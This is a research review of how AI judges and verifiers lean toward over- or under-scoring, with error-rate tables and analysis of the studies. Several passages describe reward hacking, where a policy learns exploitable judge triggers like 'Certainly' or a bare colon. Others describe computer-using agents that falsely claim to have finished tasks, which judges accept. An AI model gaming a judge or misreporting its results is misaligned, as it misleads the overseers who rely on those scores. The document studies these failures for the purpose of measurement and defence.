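# Optimistic and pessimistic AI judges, and what they do to the systems trained on them

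## What does it mean for an AI judge to be optimistic or pessimistic?

An AI judge is a trained model that scores another AI system's output. It is usually a language model that reads a task and an attempt at it, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images and so can score screenshots, video or generated pictures. A judge is *optimistic* if its scores are, on average, higher than the work's true quality, and *pessimistic* if they are lower. Accuracy, the usual measure of how good a judge is, does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

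The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 grade chatbot answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key, and found that it agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists several forms a verdict can take, including scores on a scale, yes/no answers, choices between two outputs and multiple-choice selections. The process is much the same for each. The model receives the work and instructions in a prompt and generates text, and a program extracts the verdict. A judge is one kind of *verifier*, a term for any automatic checker, such as a program that runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with an answer key.

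The simplest use of a judge is to report a success rate. Someone runs an agent on many tasks, the judge marks each run, and the success rate is the share that passes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is common for computer-using agents, which operate software by clicking and typing. Hand-written checks cover only a handful of tasks, and labelling about a thousand recorded runs by hand took the team roughly 800 hours.

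Judges are also used for best-of-n selection, in which a system answers one prompt several times and keeps the answer with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out that only the order of the scores within a prompt matters here, not their absolute level. If four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and its expected quality is about 0.74.

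Finally, a judge can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where its scores determine which outputs the training algorithm makes more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The judge's errors can therefore change how the policy behaves, as well as the score reported for it.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

A yes/no verdict is correct when the judge accepts good work or rejects bad work. Accepting bad work is a *false accept* (false positive), and rejecting good work is a *false reject* (false negative). The false-accept rate is the share of bad work that the judge accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of good work that it rejects, so the two rates have different denominators.

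Suppose two judges mark the same 100 runs of an agent, 50 of which are good. Judge A wrongly accepts 15 runs and wrongly rejects 5. Judge B wrongly accepts 5 and wrongly rejects 15.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted | 45 | 35 |
| Good runs rejected (false rejects) | 5 | 15 |
| Bad runs accepted (false accepts) | 15 | 5 |
| Bad runs rejected | 35 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
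| False-accept rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-reject rate | 10% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 40% |

Both judges are right 80 times out of 100. But the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and A reports 60% while B reports 40%.

The *signed gap* captures this difference. It is the average judge score minus the average true score, and Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call a verifier optimistic where the gap is positive and pessimistic where it is negative. Counting an accept as 1 and a reject as 0, judge A has a gap of +0.10 and judge B a gap of −0.10. In terms of the error rates, if $s$ is the share of the work that is truly good,

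$$\text{signed gap} = (1-s)\times\text{false-accept rate} \;-\; s\times\text{false-reject rate}.$$

For judge A, the gap is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Because the formula includes the success rate $s$, the gap can change with $s$ even if the judge's error rates stay fixed.

Two other useful measures don't show whether a judge is optimistic or pessimistic. *Youden's J* is 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that accepts everything, scores 0. Judges A and B both score 0.6. J matters for training because purely random errors multiply the learning signal by roughly J. *Selection error* is how often a judge prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting one half. If errors are independent, either judge, given one good run and one bad run, prefers the bad one 3% of the time and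 ties 34% of the time, for a selection error of 0.20. The only difference is that when they tie, A usually accepts both runs and B usually rejects both.

Real judges can have similar overall accuracy but make different errors. On the 1,019 runs that Sun and colleagues labelled, Claude-Haiku-4-5 was 84.5% accurate and Gemini-2.5-Flash 83.3%. Claude-Haiku-4-5 accepted 80.9% of the successful runs and caught 87.2% of the failed ones, while Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted 95.5% and caught only 74.0%. About 43% of the runs were true successes. At these rates, Gemini-2.5-Flash would report a success rate of roughly 56% and Claude-Haiku-4-5 roughly 42%. Claude-Haiku-4-5's figure is nearly right even though it rejects almost a fifth of the successful runs, because there are more failed runs and it wrongly accepts almost enough of them to offset those rejections. A near-zero gap between the reported and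 true success rates is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate on individual runs.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measure direction differently, using the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, which they call leniency. By this measure, judge A's leniency is 75% and judge B's is 25%. They had 10 models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied, in 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but on the 124 items where nearly all combinations agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The reference labels on those items came from the judges' own majority vote, so this measures how judges differ from one another and would miss a bias toward accepting or rejecting that nearly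 all of them share.

### Graded scores and the true reward

The signed gap works the same way for graded scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code review in which the judge gave 4 out of 5 and the human gave 2, a gap of +2. Averaging the gaps over many items gives the judge's lean, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Grok 4.3 scored only 2.01% above human experts on average, the smallest upward lean among the four lenient judges. Yet its typical error, 13.03 percentage points, was the largest of all five judges tested. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore report the mean absolute error, which ignores signs, alongside the signed difference.

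All of this requires a true score to subtract from the judge's. Human labels usually serve as the true score, but humans disagree, particularly on subjective questions. Researchers who want to see exactly what a policy learned from a faulty verifier instead pick tasks that have a perfect checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic problems. Arunkumar and colleagues use rules that allow or block an agent's actions across 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts justify each decision. In both setups, the policy trains on the faulty verifier's scores while the perfect checker separately scores the same attempts. Researchers can use the checker's score, called the *true reward*, to tell whether a rise in the judge's score reflects a rise in quality.

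### Leans, preferences and pairwise comparison

Much of the research on judge bias is not about optimism or pessimism. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tested whether judges favor answers in a particular position in the prompt, longer answers, or their own answers. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. When they padded lists with reworded copies of the items, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Their evidence on self-preference was inconclusive. Order still affects newer judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the answers flipped 32% of verdicts for a small Qwen model and about 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models.

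These preferences make a judge optimistic or pessimistic only when they raise or lower absolute scores. In a head-to-head comparison, a judge that favors long answers overrates the long answer relative to the short one, but overrates nothing on average. If padding instead lifts an answer's score from 3 to 4, the judge will tend to be optimistic about a system that pads, and perhaps pessimistic about a terse one. Position preference has no direct counterpart when a judge sees one output at a time, but a preference for familiar style does. That preference may explain part of the result for Gemini 3.7 Flash above, since another Gemini model wrote the answers it was marking. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise this possibility but did not test it.

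Pairwise comparison can hide a judge's optimism or pessimism. If a judge adds one point to every score, the difference between any two scores stays the same, and so does the winner. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), instructing judges to play a strict role lowered their average scores by 0.754 on Korean essays and by 0.613 on text summaries, both highly significant, while the effect on rankings was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes the advantage of comparisons over absolute ratings to where the ratings sat on the scale, not to how they ordered the papers. The advantage disappeared when the two methods were compared using each one's own base rate.

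(A lean can still surface in comparisons if it is uneven. A judge that overrates only confident-sounding work will pick the wrong winner whenever confidence and quality come apart.)

Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether either output was good, since two failures still produce a winner, so it is a poor way to find out whether a judge is too generous. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. The model still kept naming winners when it had to choose, and its choices often flipped on repetition. Pairwise judging is nevertheless a decent way to choose between answers. Landesberg found that it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovered 61.2% of the possible gain from choosing the better of two answers, against 21.1% with separate scores.

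### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many of the training experiments on faulty verifiers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of attempts (16 in the training of the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)), and a judge or another verifier scores each one. The algorithm computes each attempt's *group-relative advantage* by subtracting the group's mean score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight attempts, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58, whether or not the judge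 was right about it. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a state known as *saturation*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) attributes what the policy learns from a prompt to disagreement within its group. Of the two variants in that title, Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score.

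### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Besides having a direction, a judge's errors can be random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if, once the true quality is fixed, it is independent of the prompt and the output, as when a program flips one verdict in five. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some feature of the prompt or output. Their examples include a verifier that rejects correct answers written in a certain notation and one that accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly". Random error rates stay constant through training, but systematic error rates can change as the policy produces the feature more or less often.

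*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines an *exploitable* error as a systematic false accept whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The survey cites language-model judges that approve a response containing only a colon, which any policy could learn to write. A misprint in an answer key also causes a systematic error, but training has little to reinforce if the policy almost never gives the misprinted answer.

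Accuracy and the signed gap don't show which failed runs a judge accepts. Judge A's 15 false accepts might be scattered at random over the failed runs, or they might all be runs that ended with a confident claim of success. The table above would be the same in either case, but a policy can learn only the second pattern.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibrating a judge usually means comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, then adjusting the judge, or the numbers reported from it, until the results match the labels. Calibration can also mean that a judge's probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, about 80% of the runs it gives an 80% chance of being good are good. Landesberg measured this second kind of calibration in a judge that compared pairs of answers. The average error was 0.12 when the judge stated a probability outright and 0.27 when the probability came from the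 model's internal token probabilities.

A judge with calibrated confidence can still give biased verdicts. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 runs a 60% chance of being good, and 60 of them are. The judge is perfectly calibrated, and its average probability equals the true success rate. But if the evaluator passes every run rated above 50%, the reported success rate is 100%.

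## Which way do judges of text lean, and what sets the direction?

Language models that grade text usually err by accepting too much, with clear exceptions. The same model can go from lenient to strict if its instructions, examples or pass mark change. The direction of the error also depends on the quality of the work. When the work contains few mistakes, a judge that misses most of them can still report too low a success rate, because it may wrongly reject more work than it wrongly accepts.

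### Judges that rarely reject

*Beyond Consensus* by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), a different work from the 2026 paper with the same short title, has some of the starkest numbers. They had 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs written by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of them.

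Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy didn't show this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, and only 2% were rejected by all 14.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, and accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other. This makes it pessimistic on this data, where 92.5% of the feedback was valid and 7.5% was invalid. Its false accepts add about 3.5 percentage points to the reported success rate (46.5% of 7.5%), but its false rejects remove about 15 (16.2% of 92.5%). By comparison, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid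 feedback overestimates the rate by only about 2 points. The largest error that Jain and colleagues found for any single judge was an underestimate of the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, 75.2% against a human figure of 92.8%.

If half of the feedback had been invalid, the same error rates would have made both judges optimistic, Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 15 points and the more typical judge by about 36.

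### Separating skill from leniency

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple model that makes this dependence easier to see. They had 11 language models mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers supplied. Some of the judges also marked their own answers. The task was easy enough that individual human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, so there was little doubt about the true scores.

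Their model describes a judge with two probabilities. With probability $P_c$, the judge gives the right verdict. The rest of the time it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability $P_+$, whatever the answer was. The judge therefore accepts a good answer with probability $P_c+(1-P_c)P_+$ and a bad one with probability $(1-P_c)P_+$. The difference between the two is $P_c$, which makes $P_c$ the same quantity as Youden's J. The false-accept and false-reject rates add up to $1-P_c$, so

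$$P_+=\frac{\text{false-accept rate}}{\text{false-accept rate}+\text{false-reject rate}}.$$

Substituting both into the formula for the signed gap, where $s$ is the true success rate, gives

$$\text{signed gap}=(1-P_c)(P_+-s).$$

So a judge is optimistic about systems that succeed less often than $P_+$ and pessimistic about systems that succeed more often. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the code feedback, $P_+$ is about 0.74. With those error rates, the judge would overrate a policy that succeeds 30% of the time and would start to underrate it once training had pushed its success rate past about 74%.

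Thakur and colleagues found that $P_+$ was above 0.5 for 10 of the 11 language models. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 Turbo had the same $P_c$, 0.87, but their $P_+$ values were 0.90 and 0.69. The nine models they marked had an average true score of about 70%, so the formula predicts that Llama-3-70B would overstate scores by 2.6 points and that GPT-4 Turbo would be about right. The actual average gaps were +2.7 and −1.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo is lenient in the sense that its guesses favor "correct", yet it gave slightly lower scores than the humans did.

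The eleventh judge, JudgeLM-7B, is fine-tuned for judging. Its estimated $P_+$ was only 0.19, which would make it very strict, but in the same paper it scored eight of the nine models higher than humans did. The estimate is hard to reconcile with those scores, so it is poor evidence that some language-model judges are pessimistic.

The leniency also varied by type of mistake. When a weak model's answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it 98.3% of the time. It rejected only 33.9% of answers that were right but incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that left out some of the numerals after their names, although the human guidelines counted such answers as wrong. Llama-3-70B rejected 96.6% of the first kind and 23.3% of the second. Some of what looks like general leniency may therefore be a looser standard for near misses.

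### Judges that lean the other way

Reward models give better evidence of pessimism. They output a numerical score instead of a written verdict, so using one as a yes/no judge requires choosing a threshold above which an answer passes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of three reward models. AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted only 2.0% of bad answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, but wrongly rejected 39.2% of good ones. By comparison, Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of good ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

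| Judge | Task | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | J | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on student code | 46.5% | 16.2% | 0.37 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming problems | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 69% |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 40% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 5% |

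AceMath-7B-RM would underrate any system that solves more than about 5% of its problems. It also has the highest J in the table, so its pessimism isn't a sign that it is bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

These rates come from different datasets, and El Mansouri and colleagues made their own bad answers by changing the numbers in correct ones or, for code, adding bugs. Such mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself, so AceMath-7B-RM might let through more than 2.0% of bad answers in practice. Lowering its threshold would also produce fewer false rejects and more false accepts, so its lean depends on the threshold as well as the model.

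Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. Rules that match a final answer against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and language models that compare answers mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but neither pattern is universal. Unit tests, for instance, tend to let wrong programs through. But when a language model wrote tests to address this problem, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

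The work being judged also affects the direction. One judge in the survey graded answers without a reference, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. Presumably a strong model's mistakes look more like correct answers. The same judge rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. So a judge can be too lenient with convincing mistakes and too harsh on correct answers to hard problems, and its overall lean will depend on how many of each it sees.

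### Examples in the judge's prompt

Judge prompts often include a few worked examples, each showing an answer and the verdict it should get. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects how lenient the judge is. A vision-language model answered questions about short videos. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer without seeing the videos. Its verdict was whichever word, "yes" or "no", it gave the higher probability.

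The judge's prompt contained four examples. The researchers varied how many had a "yes" verdict and kept the answers being judged identical, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and another language model settled their disagreements. On the first benchmark, NExT-QA, the human labels accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge did this:

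| Verdicts in the four examples | Acceptance rate | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate. Three "no" examples had no comparable effect in the other direction. The pattern was similar on the second benchmark, MSVD-QA, where acceptance was 19.5 points above the human rate with yes-heavy examples and within a point of it with no-heavy ones.

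The yes-heavy examples turned almost all of the judge's errors into false accepts, but its accuracy stayed about as poor as before. On NExT-QA, it made 73 mistakes with these examples and between 63 and 82 with the others.

The main weakness is that there was only one yes-heavy set, and it differed from the others in another way. NExT-QA has causal, temporal and descriptive questions. The other sets in the table each had two causal examples and one of each other type, while the yes-heavy set had two temporal examples and one of each other type. Ahmad and colleagues give three reasons to think this wasn't the cause:

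- The answers were identical across conditions, so the examples can't have changed the verdicts by changing the answers. This is right, but the type of question in the examples could still have affected the judge directly.
- Scores differed by only about 9 points between question types, which makes a jump of almost 30 points from swapping one example seem implausible. But this compares the questions being graded, and what matters here is the effect of the questions in the prompt.
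- When the prompt contained just one example, "yes" examples led to higher scores than "no" examples, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. There were only two examples of each kind, though, and on NExT-QA one of the "yes" examples gave a slightly lower score than one of the "no" examples. These scores are also from the full test sets, where the example could have changed the answers too.

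The balance of verdicts is still the most likely explanation, since changing one example's question type would need a surprisingly large effect to produce this result. Testing a set with mostly "yes" verdicts and the usual mix of question types would settle the question.

It is less clear why the effect went only one way. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward "yes", so "yes" examples pushed it further, while "no" examples first had to cancel that lean. But their data show little sign of an existing lean. With balanced examples on NExT-QA, the judge accepted answers slightly less often than the humans did, and its errors were about evenly split. They didn't record how close the "yes" and "no" probabilities were, which would have tested the idea. They also tried only one small judge and one no-heavy set per benchmark, and four "no" examples might have had a larger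 effect than three.

The judge prompt that Jain and colleagues printed contains one worked example, with the verdict "valid". That example might explain part of their judges' leniency, but they didn't test whether an example with an "invalid" verdict would have made the judges stricter.

### Telling a judge to be strict

An obvious remedy for a lenient judge is to tell it to be harsher. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SoundnessBench* on 12 models that had to decide whether a research proposal was methodologically sound. They built the proposals from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by extracting each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. They labeled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores ICLR's reviewers had given the paper.

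With a standard prompt, the models accepted 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. The researchers then used an "aggressive" prompt, which told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified. The false-accept rate fell to 19.9%, but the models now accepted only 36.2% of the sound proposals. J was 0.18 with the standard prompt and 0.16 with the aggressive one. The instruction made the judges accept far less often, and on average they were no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. (The strict-role instruction described earlier likewise lowered scores without detectably changing rankings.)

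The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the standard prompt, rejecting 64.6% of the unsound proposals and accepting 74.6% of the sound ones. With the aggressive prompt it was useless because it rejected every proposal, including the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more lenient with the standard prompt, rejecting only 28.2% of the unsound proposals. The aggressive prompt raised this to 72.2% and lowered its acceptance of sound proposals from 97.2% to 66.4%. Its J rose from 0.25 to 0.39.

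A strict prompt can help a very lenient judge, because a judge that accepts nearly everything rarely acts on the flaws it can detect. But the same wording made a fairly balanced judge far too strict. The acceptance rate falls in both cases, so someone who adds "be strict" to a prompt can't tell which has happened without checking the verdicts against trusted labels.

The conference reviewers behind the labels in this experiment had read the full papers, including results that the models never saw, so some proposals labeled "unsound" may have looked sound without those results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same information that the models got, with one researcher per proposal. Measured against the researchers' labels, the false-accept rate with the standard prompt was still 64.8%.

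The models did respond to the content. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly didn't test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's acceptance rate fell from 77.0% to 1.0%. As with the trivia answers, the judge caught blatant errors but had much more trouble with subtle ones.

### Is the lean a side effect of training models to be helpful?

Ho and colleagues found little evidence that the leniency comes from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. An assistant that people rewarded for being agreeable might also grade leniently, but the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B behaved similarly with the standard prompt. Scale didn't remove the leniency either. The 2B version of Qwen3.5 rejected 31.0% of unsound proposals, while the 35B version rejected 19.2%. Both comparisons cover only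 the Qwen3.5 family, so they don't rule out an effect of instruction tuning in other models.

A related experiment on forecasting does suggest that later training matters, but in no consistent direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked for the probability that things would go well and, separately, for the probability that they wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their measure, which they call skew, is

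$$\text{skew}=P(\text{success})-\bigl(100-P(\text{failure})\bigr),$$

with both probabilities in percent. A model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure has a skew of +10, and they call a positive skew optimistic. By this measure 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

"Optimistic" is a questionable name for this skew. The formula can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure swap places. A model that gives 40% to success and 70% to failure also has a skew of +10, even though it rates failure as more likely. The result shows that 14 models tended to overrate the probability of whichever event the question named. Cho and Koshiyama also look at the two probabilities separately for some models, and find that GPT-5.4-mini gave average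 probabilities above 50% to both good and bad outcomes.

A judge asked "Is this correct?" might lean toward "yes" for the same reason that a forecaster overestimates the probability of the event in the question. If so, asking "Is this wrong?" should produce too many rejections. The experiment doesn't test this, since it involved no grading.

A model's skew in forecasting doesn't carry over well to judging research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had a negative skew on the forecasts but accepted 71.8% of the unsound proposals with the standard prompt, while GPT-5.4 had a skew of +10.0 and accepted only 35.4%. Even within forecasting, the sign of the skew depended on the question. In a small pilot with seven models, every model had a positive skew when asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, but six had a negative skew when asked how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting.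 When a scenario stated the relevant probability, all the models repeated it and the skew disappeared. A judge given a reference answer may be closer to that situation than to open-ended forecasting.

Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their assistant versions in five pairs from the Qwen family and four from Llama. The training that turned the base models into assistants lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so those pairs are less reliable. If grading behaves at all similarly, instruction tuning does not consistently make judges more lenient.

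Prompting also worked poorly here, this time because it corrected too little. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew.

### Correcting the results instead of the judge

An alternative is to leave the judges unchanged and correct for their lean afterwards. Jain and colleagues developed two ways to do this for their code feedback, both of which need some human labels.

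Their *minority veto* counts a piece of feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. Each judge rarely rejects feedback, so four rejections are fairly strong evidence of a problem, even when the other ten judges accept it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. When they used it to estimate how often each of the six labelled models gave valid feedback, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

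The veto is also less affected by missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, mostly because of formatting problems. A majority vote needs eight judges to say "valid", so a missing verdict has the same effect as a rejection. Before the researchers repaired the data, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto counts only explicit rejections. But no voting rule can catch the invalid feedback that all 14 judges accepted, and the researchers needed the human labels to find the best threshold, which was four.

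Their second method estimates the judges' error rates and works backwards to the true success rates. If model $i$ gives valid feedback a fraction $g_i$ of the time, then judge $j$ should accept this share of its feedback:

$$g_i\times(\text{share of valid feedback } j \text{ accepts})+(1-g_i)\times(\text{share of invalid feedback } j \text{ accepts}).$$

Each of the 14 models judges all 14, which gives 196 observed acceptance rates. A regression finds the best-fitting values for 42 unknowns, which are one success rate for each model and two acceptance rates for each judge. Where human labels exist, a penalty keeps the estimates close to the rates calculated from those labels, with the most weight on how often each judge rejects invalid feedback.

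The labels are essential, because a high acceptance rate could mean either that the feedback is good or that the judge is lenient. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for a single model were enough to match the best voting rule. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over the six possible choices of which model to leave out. (The 2.8 points for the veto is the worst of six errors, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.)

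The regression corrects only the reported success rate. It doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so by itself it can't pick the best of several answers or fix the reward for a particular attempt in training. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. That was probably close enough to true here, since the six labelled models all gave valid feedback between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time. The assumption would fail for a judge like the one whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded got stronger.

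## Which way do vision-language judges lean?

Vision-language models that check the work of computer-using agents also tend to accept too much. The best evidence comes from OSReward, the set of human-labelled runs that Sun and colleagues built. Of the 27 judges they tested, 23 had a higher false-accept rate than false-reject rate. On average, the judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Evidence on robot video is scarcer and more mixed. Two Gemini models that judged the same clips leaned in opposite directions.

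### How OSReward measures the lean

Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators independently reviewed each recorded run in full, including every screenshot and action and the agent's written reasoning. They agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers settled the disagreements together, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems. That left 440 successes and 579 failures.

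The annotators counted a run as a failure if the agent gave even a correct answer without finding or checking it in the environment. The judges' prompt included the same rule, plus a warning that the agent's history might contain false claims of success. The judges saw the text of every step but only the last five screenshots.

| Judge | False accepts, all runs | False rejects, all runs | False accepts, hard runs | False rejects, hard runs |
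|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4-8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Average of all 27 | 23.2% | 6.9% | 59.1% | 21.7% |

The true success rate is 43%, but it would be 74% as judged by Qwen3-VL-30B, 46% by Claude-Opus-4-8 and 36% by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception to the judges' general tendency to overestimate success.

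The hard subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about, and only 30% of the 284 are successes. The average judge was right on 52% of these runs. The best judge, Claude-Opus-4-8, was right on 69.7%, which is also what a judge would score by rejecting every run. It accepted about 30% of the failures and rejected about 30% of the successes. Because failures outnumber successes, its verdicts would still give a success rate of 42%, which is 12 points too high.

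Sun and colleagues deliberately picked failures for this subset that look like completed tasks, so a high false-accept rate is partly due to that selection. The subset is good for comparing judges, but it doesn't measure how often a judge would encounter such runs in practice.

### Failures that read like successes

Sun and colleagues call a run a *false success* if the agent announces that it has finished but has failed. In one example, the agent had to run a particular command in a terminal. The command never appears on the screen, but the agent's account makes the task sound complete. In another, the agent enters a plausible spreadsheet formula and saves the file, but the formula returns zero even though the numbers it should use are visibly nonzero.

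The team found that two-thirds of the judges' mistakes were accepting an unfinished task. They say this was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose error rates imply about 119 false rejects and only 45 false accepts, but it does fit the lenient majority of judges.

Why do judges miss these failures? Sun and colleagues changed one part of the judge's input at a time:

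- Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts.
- Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of the verdicts.
- Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed about as many (6% to 9%).

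They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's written account than on the screen, and that this makes them lenient. The experiments are good evidence that judges rely heavily on the text, although the team always left in at least one screenshot. The link to leniency is plausible but less certain. Judges became less accurate without the text, so it helps them overall, and the team reported the change in accuracy but not in false accepts. A more direct test would be to delete only the agent's closing claim of success and see whether false accepts fall.

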